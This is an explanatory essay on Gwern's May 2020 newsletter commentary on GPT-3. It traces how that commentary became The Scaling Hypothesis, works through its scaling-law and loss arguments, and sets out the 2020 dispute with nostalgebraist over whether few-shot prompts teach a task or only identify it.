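# Gwern's May 2020 newsletter on GPT-3: what it claimed, how others reacted and how it aged

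## What was the May 2020 newsletter, and what had OpenAI just published?

The May 2020 issue of the *Gwern.net* newsletter carried a long commentary on GPT-3, a language model that the San Francisco AI laboratory OpenAI had described in a paper a few days earlier. The newsletter's author, Gwern Branwen, is a pseudonymous essayist who writes about statistics, genetics, psychology and AI. Gwern had already experimented at length with the previous model, GPT-2. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that June that Gwern had got it to write poetry, compose music and "sort of" play chess (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post*, 2020, an audio reading of Alexander's post).

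Gwern argued in the commentary that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples only because OpenAI had made it larger, and that this was a major sign of where AI was heading. Gwern later moved the commentary into an essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and kept expanding that essay, which is where most people who know the argument found it. Establishing what Gwern predicted, and how early, requires separating the original commentary from the later essay, which is only partly possible.

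### Language models, pretraining and loss

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. After "the capital of France is", a good one puts most of its probability on "Paris". To write, the model chooses a next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are neural networks, which calculate these probabilities through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply and add by are called parameters, and programmers don't set them by hand. The number of parameters is usually used as a rough measure of a model's size.

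Pretraining sets the parameters. Engineers feed the network an enormous body of text (for the GPT models, mostly web pages) and have it predict each next piece. After every batch, they adjust all the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. The "pre" is there because in 2020 a second stage, called fine-tuning, normally followed. Engineers then trained the network further on thousands of labelled examples of the one job they wanted done, such as translation or answering questions.

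The score in this game is called the loss, and lower is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that actually came next, its loss on that piece is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/256 gives a loss of eight. The loss on a whole text is the average over all its pieces. A program that guesses blindly among the 256 possible values of a byte therefore has a loss of eight bits per character. In Gwern's rough illustration, just learning how common each letter and the space are lowers this to about five. No model can reach zero, because people do not write predictably enough. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead and give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a loss in nats has to be converted before it can be compared with one in bits.

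### The GPT-3 paper

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* on 28 May 2020. The paper introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the 1.5 billion in GPT-2 from the year before. The design had hardly changed. Both models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation, and other laboratories had been building larger transformers too. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger and machine-learning practitioner who wrote about the paper within days of its release, quotes the paper's list of earlier model sizes: 213 million parameters for the original transformer, then 300 million, 1.5 billion for GPT-2, 8 billion, 11 billion and, most recently, 17 billion. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest of these.

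Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Gwern estimated the cost at around $5 million. That was a lot for a machine-learning experiment at the time, though the computation was only about twice what OpenAI had earlier estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program.

What was unusual was the testing. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 for any of their tests. They wrote the task into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and usually put some worked examples there as well. nostalgebraist illustrates the method with questions about capital cities. Stripped to its pairs, the prompt looks like this:

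> France: Paris. Spain: Madrid. Lithuania: Vilnius. Brazil:

Here GPT-3 predicts the next piece of text, as it did throughout pretraining. After three such pairs, the most likely continuation is "Brasília". Nobody has told it the rule. Answering doesn't change the network's parameters, so nothing carries over to the next user's prompt.

This is few-shot learning. A one-shot prompt has one worked example, and a zero-shot prompt has none, only an instruction or the bare question. Only worked examples count, so the prompt above has three, though nostalgebraist also counts the unanswered question and gets four. Brown and colleagues often used many more, such as 32 for SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and 50 for arithmetic. They tried some forty tasks, including translation, arithmetic, unscrambling anagrams and analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance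 test.

GPT-2 had already managed a cruder version of this. OpenAI's researchers found that when they typed "tl;dr", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a passage, the model would often continue with something like a summary. This was zero-shot prompting, meaning that the prompt contained no examples of the task, and the results were interesting but not very useful. With GPT-3, putting examples in the prompt became the main method. OpenAI described the result as meta-learning, or learning how to learn, because the network had supposedly acquired a general ability during pretraining to work out a task from examples. Gwern adopted this description and built on it, while nostalgebraist doubted that the paper had shown much learning of this kind.

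OpenAI did little to publicize the release. Gwern complained that there was no blog post, no media campaign and hardly any interest from researchers, and said this was why the newsletter went into more depth than usual. The complaint fits the field at large better than it fits Gwern's own readers. That week's archive of the discussion forum LessWrong, as mirrored by GreaterWrong (2020), includes a summary of GPT-3 by Leo Gao on 2 June and an issue of Rohin Shah's AI alignment newsletter, with GPT-3's meta-learning in the title, on 3 June. These early commentators had little to go on beyond the paper and the samples OpenAI had released with it. OpenAI opened the model to a limited group of outside users only later that summer.

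### The text Gwern sent and the text online now

Gwern posted a link to the newsletter on LessWrong on 2 June 2020, five days after the paper came out, under the title *May Gwern.net newsletter w GPT-3 commentary*, so some version was public by then. The commenters there discuss the website's dark mode and how to start a blog, so the thread is little help in finding early quotations from the newsletter.

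The mailed copy is no easier to find. Gwern was moving from TinyLetter to Substack that month because TinyLetter had a limit of 5,000 subscribers, and the May issue appears in the Substack feed with the date 6 June. In that feed, Branwen's *Gwern.net Newsletter* (2021), the issue is now a single sentence sending readers to the website "due to extensive editing & expansion of the GPT-3 discussion". Gwern may already have been rewriting heavily in the first four days, or the sentence may have replaced a fuller text later; the feed doesn't show when issues were changed. Gwern also warned subscribers that Substack cut off long issues, so some may never have received the full commentary by email.

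On the website, Gwern's *May 2020 News* (2020) still has the section heading "On GPT-3: Meta-Learning, Scaling, Implications, And Deep Theory", with a line of links to the paper and to samples under it. The commentary is gone, and the page's source file has a note in its place: "Moved to 'The Scaling Hypothesis'". The file's creation date is 26 December 2019, five months before the GPT-3 paper came out. Presumably Gwern created blank pages for the coming year's issues all at once.

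Further down, the file still contains two leftover markers for footnotes 17 and 18, beside a note that refers readers to footnote 18 of the essay for a comparison of how well GPT-3 and people predict text. That comparison is now footnote 20 in the essay. Most likely, it was once a footnote on the newsletter page, moved to the essay with the rest, and was renumbered as Gwern added more notes above it.

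Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates Branwen (2020), *The scaling hypothesis*, to 28 May 2020, the day of the GPT-3 paper. Gwern may well have begun writing that day, but the version people read today cannot date from then, because it includes a good deal of later material. In a LessWrong comment at the end of July, Gwern was still directing people to the newsletter page for the GPT-3 discussion. In *July 2020 News* (2020), which the Substack feed dates to 20 August, Gwern calls the discussion an essay and reports having "considerably expanded" it. The date it got its own page is unknown.

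Gwern must have written the oldest passages in the essay within days of the GPT-3 paper's publication, because they describe Jukebox, a music generator that OpenAI released at the end of April 2020, as being from "just weeks ago" and say that GPT-3 has "sunk almost without a trace". The summary at the top of the same page says that GPT-3 finally attracted public notice once people could try it for themselves, so Gwern must have written it later in the summer at the earliest.

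The passages about rival laboratories, chiefly Google Brain and DeepMind, are also later than the newsletter. Gwern first wrote them in that same LessWrong comment at the end of July, and the essay repeats much of its wording. The comment was on a post asking whether AI was in an "overhang", in which the means to build much more powerful systems already existed but nobody had used them. The post was new at the time, as the readers' comments on Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang* (2020) are from 28 July. One sentence in the passages also lists iGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in mid-June, so it could not have been in the version that Gwern linked on 2 June. Gwern kept revising the passages after July. One aside is dated "a quarter year on from GPT-3", which would be about the end of August, and another describes the situation on 26 October 2020.

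A footnote about researchers' unwillingness to make specific predictions is from December 2020. Later additions are fewer. The explanation of why large networks generalise cites a paper from 2021, and an appendix on whether such models are agents discusses SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022. After the question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, there is now a bracketed reply, "Roughly, yes", signed "Editor" and dated 19 October 2025.

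Most of the essay has no such marks, including the parts a reader would most like to date: the long account of why pretraining should work and the estimates of what larger models would cost. Gwern may also have added to sections whose core is probably early. The list of cases in which bigger networks behaved better, for example, includes the Vision Transformer, which Google researchers published only in October 2020. The evidence for an early date is stronger for the main thesis than for any particular sentence. On 10 June Scott Alexander reported that Gwern and nostalgebraist disagreed "pretty strongly" about what GPT-3 implied, and in a comment at the end of July Gwern credited the newsletter page with the point that a few believers in large neural networks had foreseen all this. An undated forecast in the essay is probably from 2020, because the text around it is so often written from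 the standpoint of that year. In most cases it is impossible to tell whether Gwern made the forecast in June, with only the paper and OpenAI's samples to go on, or in November, after months of watching people use the model.

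## What did Gwern say GPT-3 showed, and on what argument?

Gwern's argument starts from GPT-3's few-shot learning, which nobody had designed into it. The measured gains from making models larger had not begun to run out, and GPT-3 was crude and cheap compared with what was already possible, so much larger and better models were affordable. Gwern concluded that size and varied data may be most of what intelligence requires.

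The mailed text is gone, so the argument is available only as worded in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Its outline is probably the original one, because the heading left on the newsletter page lists much the same topics in the same order.

### An ability nobody designed

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues describe meta-learning as two loops. The outer loop is pretraining, in which the model develops a wide range of skills. The inner loop runs within a single prompt, where the model uses those skills to identify what the examples have in common. Training doesn't directly reward the inner loop, because the model only predicts the next piece of text.

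Gwern's explanation was that GPT-3's attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a text draw on earlier ones, had come to work as "fast weights". These are temporary settings that the network computes from each prompt, on top of the parameters fixed in training. Gwern argued that internet text is so varied that a network predicts it better if it can adjust to each new passage.

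The best support for the claim that size made the difference is a comparison within the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) each. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, adding worked examples to the prompt cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by about 10 percentage points, to 86.4%. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 isolates the effect of size less well, because GPT-3 also had more varied training data and a slightly different attention pattern.

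Gwern calls the meta-learning "unpredicted", which is too strong in OpenAI's case. Brown and colleagues wrote that learning from the prompt might improve with scale, as the loss did, and they presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. They also left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it has seen in training, and nostalgebraist and others pressed them on this.

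### Scaling curves that had not bent

OpenAI had reason to expect gains from a larger model. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss of a transformer depends on its size, its data and the computation spent on training it. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted three formulas, each for the case in which the other two quantities are not the bottleneck:

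- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode vocabulary and position)
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which these models read text
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the computation in petaflop/s-days, spent as efficiently as possible

These are power laws, which appear as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. Each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and each tenfold increase in computation cuts it by about 11%. The network's shape, such as its depth or width, hardly mattered within a wide range. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that the best way to use ten times more computation is to make the model five times larger and train it on only twice as much data. This explains why GPT-3 was so large for the amount of text it was trained on.

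Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the trend lines at the upper end. They noted that the loss has to level off somewhere above zero, but in 2020 no one knew where. GPT-3 extended the compute trend by another two orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues found only small deviations from the predicted curve.

This surprised Gwern, who had taken the results of several recent large models, including Google's T5 and Meena and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, as signs that the gains from scale were starting to shrink. Gwern had thought further growth might be hard to justify once models reached about 100 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues cite other researchers who saw a gain of only 1.5% on LAMBADA when the record-holding model doubled in size, and who argued that ever more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then beat the record on that test by eight points without any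 examples in the prompt.

So the paper changed Gwern's view, at least on how soon the returns would fade. But the curves measure text prediction. They don't show how large a model must be to add numbers or follow an argument, and Gwern thought the standard benchmarks also missed much of what was new in GPT-3's writing.

### A crude and cheap first version

Gwern called GPT-3 "scary" mainly because it was so far from the best system anyone could have built. The architecture dated from 2018. The model read text in one direction only, could take in just 2,048 tokens at a time, and had never seen an image. It also received text as tokens that don't show the spelling of words or the individual digits of numbers, which Gwern blamed for much of its trouble with anagrams and arithmetic. Gwern exaggerated how poor the training data was by describing it as random web pages. Brown and colleagues drew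 16% of the training mix from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia, and filtered the web pages for quality.

Gwern thought GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, a trivial sum for a government or a large company, and that a model a hundred times larger would cost at most a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. Gwern estimated that, without better methods, models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of graphics processors and budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. That range is about right for one trillion parameters but too low for several trillion. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing a budget, a model with one trillion parameters needs about 11 times GPT-3's computation, which would cost about $55 million at Gwern's price. A model with ten trillion needs about 250 times as much computation as GPT-3, which would cost well over $1 billion.

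Gwern did expect methods to improve. The newsletter page discusses an OpenAI study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that training a network to the level of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, now took 44 times less computation than it had then. Gwern commented that the first prototype is never the best one. The essay also cites OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Once OpenAI had a working version, it trained a new one from scratch with 20% of the computation, and the new one won 98% of its games against the old.

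### Why larger networks might learn better rules

Gwern called the wider pattern the "blessings of scale". In most research, small problems are easy and large ones hard. Gwern observed that the reverse is often true of neural networks, whose training becomes more stable and results more general as the network, the data and the range of problems grow. One example is CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. In another example, Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind found that networks with memory became meta-learners, whatever their architecture, when trained by reward on a series of related tasks.

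The essay gives many such examples, nearly all of them successes. Gwern did not make a comparable search for cases where larger networks failed to improve, so the list is better evidence that the pattern is common than that it is general.

Gwern suggested a cause, drawing on several lines of research. A large network contains a vast number of possible smaller models, each a different way of fitting the data. Those that memorise examples or rely on superficial cues are the quickest to learn, and if the network or the data is small, training ends with the network still relying on them. Gwern describes this by calling neural nets "lazy".

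Arithmetic is an example of how scale could change what a network learns. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, and may be easier for a network to store than a method of addition. The table grows to a million entries for numbers below 1,000 and ten billion for numbers below 100,000, while the method stays the same size. With enough varied examples, the general rule becomes the easier way to predict the text, and further training favours it. Gwern thought this switch might be quite sudden.

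Gwern uses the same reasoning to explain few-shot learning. The internet contains countless small tasks, each in a slightly different form, and storing a separate solution for each would take up too much of the network. A general procedure for working out the task from its context takes up less. On this account, GPT-2 was too small or trained too briefly to learn that procedure.

The account fits the results, but the GPT-3 paper doesn't test it. Nobody looked inside the model for competing sub-models or observed one replacing another. Even the smooth fall in loss had no agreed explanation as late as 2025, when *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* described the reason for the power law as unclear.

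After discussing the blessings of scale, Gwern turned to the scaling hypothesis. Its strong version holds that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge more or less uniformly, training larger networks on more varied data will produce more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern compared this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. In passages written from late July onwards, Gwern contrasted the strong version with a "weak" one attributed to DeepMind, which holds that each component of intelligence would benefit from scale but researchers would first have to invent the components one by one.

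### Why predicting text might require reasoning

The scaling hypothesis requires a training task too hard for a network to solve with shortcuts alone. The pretraining thesis is that predicting human writing is such a task. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of other people, so a model that predicts it perfectly must have captured these in some form. Gwern illustrates this with a model whose loss falls as it trains, using rough figures based on experience with older networks that processed text one character at a time.

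| Loss in bits per character | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | Match the frequency of letters and spaces |
| 3–4 | Spell words, punctuate, form plurals |
| Just under 3 | Group related words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Produce sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1–2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Predict text as well as a person |

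The early gains are large and require no understanding, but later gains are tiny on this scale even when the improvement is obvious to a reader. Gwern's example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model with no grasp of gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so always getting the pronoun right lowers its average loss by only 0.014 bits per character.

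Mistakes of reasoning are rarer still. A model may write a story that describes a character as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead, or it may predict that ice cream put in a freezer will melt. Gwern estimated that correcting such errors lowers the average loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, yet they make up much of the difference between the model and a person. Gwern argued that the last bits are the "deepest" because a model can remove the remaining error only by reasoning about what the text describes. Gwern compared this with everyday life, in which nearly everyone handles nearly every action well but a few rare decisions can ruin a person.

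Gwern had never found the thesis convincing before GPT-3, despite calling it "logically impeccable". It seemed like a magic trick. Computer scientists know of several procedures that could in principle solve any problem but would need a computer larger than the universe, and text prediction might have been another. Learning to reason from text might require more text than exists, or models too large to build. The architecture might be unable to represent abstract ideas. Or the model might keep lowering its loss by absorbing facts and turns of phrase, without ever learning to reason.

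The last of these doubts is the most serious, because a steadily falling loss doesn't answer it. Even if perfect prediction would require understanding, a given improvement in prediction might not bring any. Brown and colleagues raised a similar worry, that the model might only be learning spurious details of its training text, and replied that lower loss went with better results across a broad range of language tasks. Gwern took GPT-3 as the missing practical demonstration and concluded that pretraining had needed only more computation and data than anyone had been willing to pay for.

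### The loss calculation

To estimate how much further the loss could fall, Gwern took a formula from the GPT-3 paper's plot of loss against computation:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is again in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A hypothetical GPT-4 with 1,000 times as much computation would have a C of 3.64 million and a loss of about 1.24, which is 28% lower.

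Gwern compared these figures with GPT-2's perplexity of about 10. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Gwern converted the perplexity to log₂ 10, or 3.32, and wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss to 1.73.

But 3.32 is in bits and 1.73 is almost certainly in nats. Kaplan and colleagues give their losses in nats, and their formula predicts a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 stayed close to that curve, so their 1.73 must be in nats too. If it were in bits, it would equal 1.20 nats, and reaching that loss on Kaplan's curve would take about 2,000 times GPT-3's compute.

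A perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.30 nats, so the loss fell from about 2.30 to 1.73, or by a quarter. This figure is approximate because Gwern read the first number off a chart for GPT-2's own web text and got the second from a curve fitted to a different test set. The formula also rules out a halving, which would take nearly two million times as much computation. A fall of a quarter would take about 370 times as much, which is far more believable for GPT-3, a model with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

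The correction helps Gwern's argument in one respect, because the returns no longer appear to shrink from one generation to the next. Gwern asked what another 30% fall in the loss would bring, if a 50% fall had brought few-shot learning and so much knowledge of the world. In the correct units, a fall of only 25% had brought them, and the next thousandfold increase in computation would lower the loss by slightly more than that. But the smaller figure also makes it harder to infer the model's abilities from its loss, since a modest change in the average loss accompanied a large change in what the model could do.

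A bigger uncertainty is whether the curve would continue that far. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas for computation and data eventually conflict. If developers add data as slowly as the paper recommends, then under the data formula the loss can fall only about half as fast as the compute formula predicts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate very roughly that the conflict arises at 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's computation. Gwern's GPT-4 is far beyond that point. Gwern states the condition that the curve continues for about three more orders of magnitude "before crossing over", but gives no reason to expect this.

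These losses are also per token, while the pretraining thesis uses bits per character. Kaplan and colleagues' data had about 4.2 bytes to a token, so on text of that kind GPT-3's loss comes to roughly 0.6 bits per character, below the 0.7 that Gwern gives for people. The human figure comes from different texts and a different kind of test, so GPT-3 didn't necessarily predict text better than people did, and nobody can use 0.7 as a literal threshold for understanding.

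### The forecasts

Gwern made no forecast of which abilities would appear at which size. To the question of what larger models would learn, the essay answers "I don't know". These are the claims that later events could check:

- **Size:** Developers would go well beyond GPT-3, by 100 to 1,000 times rather than ten.
- **Cost:** Models with trillions of parameters were possible and useful, on budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million.
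- **Benchmarks:** Many tests like WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, "would fall by 10t parameters", meaning ten trillion.
- **Loss:** It would drop to about 1.24 with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, if the curve held.
- **Human-level text prediction:** This would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. The largest training runs would get there in 2027 if they kept doubling every 3.4 months, which Gwern noted most people did not expect. If efficiency improved at the rate Hernandez and Brown had measured, the cost would be down to about $1 billion by 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible.
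- **Use in other systems:** Large pretrained models would become vital components of later AI systems and supply them with knowledge of the world and of language. This is in the essay's later summary.
- **Competitors:** Few organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, and an arms race was less likely still, according to the same summary. In the passages that go back to late July, Gwern added that OpenAI's rivals had the money and the hardware but not the conviction, and would not try to overtake it "until it's too late".

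## How did others read the GPT-3 paper in 2020, and who was right about few-shot learning?

Most of Gwern's forecasts depended on interpreting few-shot learning as evidence that scale had given GPT-3 a general ability to pick up new tasks. Other people disputed this interpretation within days. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that researchers showed "remarkably little interest" and that public discussion hardly went beyond the "snidely dismissive". This account may fit the first week, but it doesn't fit the summer well.

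### The reception in 2020

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published its reviews of the paper by Brown and colleagues, and these are the closest thing to a verdict from the field. One reviewer called the paper seminal, offered to fight for an oral presentation and recommended it for the best paper award. Another found the method impressive but not new, since GPT-2 had worked the same way. A third thought that either large transformers could reach a surprising level of reasoning by "crunching data" or the field needed better tests, and expected the paper to prompt a lot of new work in either case.

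The least enthusiastic NeurIPS reviewer of the GPT-3 paper saw little scientific insight in a model that differed from GPT-2 mainly in scale, and asked whether extra examples would stop helping at around 100, but still thought the paper worth accepting. The meta-reviewer similarly described the contribution as largely engineering, but accepted the paper for its strong results and thorough analysis. NeurIPS then gave it one of that year's best paper awards.

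The reviewers' praise doesn't show that Gwern was wrong about the first few days, because the conference assigned them the paper and they wrote some time after he did. But it is some evidence against the idea that the field refused to look at GPT-3. The least enthusiastic reviewer also complained of "huge media highlights" that presented GPT-3 as general artificial intelligence, so the silence can't have lasted long.

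Access to the model did much to end it. Over the summer OpenAI let selected outsiders send prompts to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that other programs can call. By mid-July people outside the field were sharing the results. MetaFilter's *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on a general discussion site, began with Gwern's collection of GPT-3 fiction, and a user soon added that the model could write web-page code from a plain description. Such demonstrations were persuasive in a way that benchmark tables weren't, but they were mainly evidence that GPT-3 was useful and didn't show what the examples in a prompt were doing.

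In a LessWrong discussion at the end of July, a commenter told Gwern that "AI anxiety" first appears in their diary on 3 June, next to a link to the newsletter's May issue. Another LessWrong reader reviewed the predictions about GPT-3 they had written in March 2019. They scored themselves correct on its release in 2020, its size of between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and its roughly 400 gigabytes of training text. They had also expected it to handle pictures, which it didn't. They predicted the model's size fairly well but listed nothing about learning from examples, the ability that everyone ended up arguing about.

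In a post read out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Scott Alexander broadly trusted both Gwern and nostalgebraist on AI and didn't feel expert enough to choose between them. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were harsher critics than nostalgebraist. In August they published an article arguing that GPT-3 had no real understanding of what it wrote about. nostalgebraist wrote a response, which Gwern lists in his *'GPT non-fiction' directory*, and later complained about detractors who shrug at a sudden leap in what machines can do.

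### nostalgebraist's objections

nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, wrote as an enthusiast for GPT-2 who had run a blog bot on it and read its output constantly. The disappointment was with the paper. Its first fault was that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2. The GPT-2 paper had shown people something they didn't know, that a transformer improves remarkably when somebody just makes it larger. By 2020 several laboratories were already acting on this, and nostalgebraist thought that any of the last few large models deserved the name "GPT-3" equally well.

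The objection to few-shot learning was more serious. If a model learns from the examples in its prompt, its accuracy should keep rising as more are added. nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-3 did better on the SuperGLUE benchmark with one example than with none, but its score barely changed with further examples. nostalgebraist had at first overlooked another plot, which showed larger models gaining more from extra examples, and conceded that it was more impressive.

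Arithmetic raised the same problem in a purer form. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 fifty solved sums before each question. nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case it hardly needed to be shown that "+" has its usual meaning. Or it might have a general ability to work out any formal system from examples, including false arithmetics where the symbols mean something else. That would be extraordinary, and nostalgebraist doubted that OpenAI believed it. In either case, it was hard to explain what the fiftieth sum was for, because it ruled out almost nothing that the first forty-nine had left open.

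One test did strike nostalgebraist as being about learning. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, and asked for a sentence using it. The paper reports only six attempts, all successful, but measures some forty other tasks in detail, most of which nostalgebraist found far less interesting.

In the comments under the post, nostalgebraist also argued that although the loss had fallen smoothly up to 175 billion parameters, scores on individual tasks had not risen in the same way. On a large fraction of tasks, including most of the reading-comprehension tests, scores seemed to have mostly levelled off by the largest model and were still below those of fine-tuned models. On several others the results were too noisy to show a trend, though some tasks, such as translation, looked more promising. nostalgebraist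 concluded that few-shot learning had no clear path to human level on most tasks.

### The replies in the thread

Gwern's replies were irritated and offered little argument. One compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the stereotypical unreasonable referee, and objected that half the paper's graphs already compared different numbers of examples. When nostalgebraist asked what Gwern thought the main significance of the paper was, Gwern answered that the scaling curves and the meta-learning made it obvious, and accused nostalgebraist of feigning ignorance. Another commenter called this uncharitable and uncalled for, and the exchange ended there.

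A commenter called dxu made the better case, arguing that a flat curve may mean either that an architecture is unsuited to a task or that the model isn't yet large enough. dxu listed eight tasks on which performance stayed flat across the small models and then rose sharply with a larger one. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw mostly noise. dxu was right about arithmetic, at least. The six smallest models scored below 20% on two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored above 50%, and GPT-3 got every sum right.

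GPT-3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers to the addition problems. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from its test and found only 17, though it searched for just two ways of writing a sum. The researchers also noticed that GPT-3 often forgot to carry the one, and took this as a sign that it was calculating. A LessWrong reader objected that a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. That is true, but such a model could not score 100% on two-digit addition, as GPT-3 did, because many of those sums need a carry.

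Like Gwern, nostalgebraist thought that the way numbers are split into tokens affected GPT-3's arithmetic, and discussed this in *bpe blues +*, a post prompted by Alexander's.

Another commenter accepted nostalgebraist's description of the paper but didn't share the disappointment. The commenter had heard of earlier papers on large transformers and was already somewhat confident that scaling would keep working, but privately expected a catch. GPT-3 could have shown that scaling had stopped working. When it didn't, the commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60% to 90%, and their estimate of the chance of transformative AI within five years rose from about 20% to 30%. This seems the right way to treat a result that confirms a prediction, and it doesn't require a view about meta-learning.

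nostalgebraist later reviewed the post and stood by most of it, above all the complaint that the word "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion. Some points went. The quarrel over the name had been silly, and "the least interesting transformer paper one can imagine in 2020" was wrong even as hyperbole. nostalgebraist had also been too sure that large transformers are basically like small ones. The most revealing admission is about the API, whose release left nostalgebraist "blindsided". It had seemed obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work, so nostalgebraist had read them as a way of illustrating the model's properties, when OpenAI meant them as the way people would use it.

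### Do the examples teach a task or identify it?

nostalgebraist explained the difficulty more clearly in a long unfinished essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Nobody learns French from a hundred translated sentences, so any ability GPT-3 had in French must have predated the prompt. The examples presumably just indicated that somebody wanted a translation.

This makes few-shot scores hard to interpret. A larger model may score higher because it is better at the task or because it is better at identifying the task from the prompt. nostalgebraist compared prompting with the way psychologists test a mouse, putting food at the end of a maze to give it a reason to show what it can do. Fine-tuning plays a similar role for a language model. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller, did roughly as well as GPT-3 did from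 a prompt. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts brought out, or most of its extra size had added very little to its abilities.

janus, another pseudonymous writer, had tested the idea on translation from French to English. OpenAI scored each set of translations with an average, and an average can't distinguish a model that always translates badly from one that usually translates well and sometimes doesn't translate at all. janus found a good deal of the latter. Given no examples, GPT-3 would sometimes produce a blank line or repeat the French. With a clearer instruction it attempted the task, and once the instruction was clear enough, further examples didn't help. A single example could even do harm, because the model sometimes treated its content as relevant to the next sentence. As nostalgebraist concedes, the experiments were simple and covered little beyond translation, but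 they fit the flat line on SuperGLUE well.

The best-known evidence on this side is in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). The researchers gave models classification and multiple-choice tasks with solved examples in the prompt, but replaced the examples' answers with random ones, so that a film review, for instance, was labelled "positive" or "negative" by chance. Accuracy hardly fell, though it did depend on whether the examples showed the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format. Since these prompts didn't show which answer goes with which text, the models must have learned that in pretraining.

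But random answers contain no rule that a model could learn, so the experiment can't show what happens when there is a rule to learn. The same year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described a mechanism that does learn from the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren explain in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) that it needs two attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention. Suppose a prompt contains word A followed by B, and A appears again later. One head has marked B as coming after A. The other, called an induction head, searches for a position with that mark and copies what it finds there, so the model predicts B. This works for strings that the model has never seen, but it is a very simple kind of learning because it only repeats earlier text.

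### A test with false arithmetic

In the 2020 thread, nostalgebraist had proposed testing the model on false arithmetics to distinguish between the two explanations. If the model has a general ability to learn formal systems, it should do about as well as on real arithmetic, or only somewhat worse, and far better than chance. Its success should also depend more on how simple the false system is than on how closely it resembles real arithmetic.

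Ye and colleagues in effect ran this test five years later, though they designed it for other reasons. They showed six models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked them to answer another. The numbers went up to 999, and the answer that fit the pattern never appeared among the examples, so the models could not copy it. A model that had only learned to recognise addition would give the ordinary answer. All six models picked up the false rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, and Phi-4, with 14 billion, were nearly perfect after eight.

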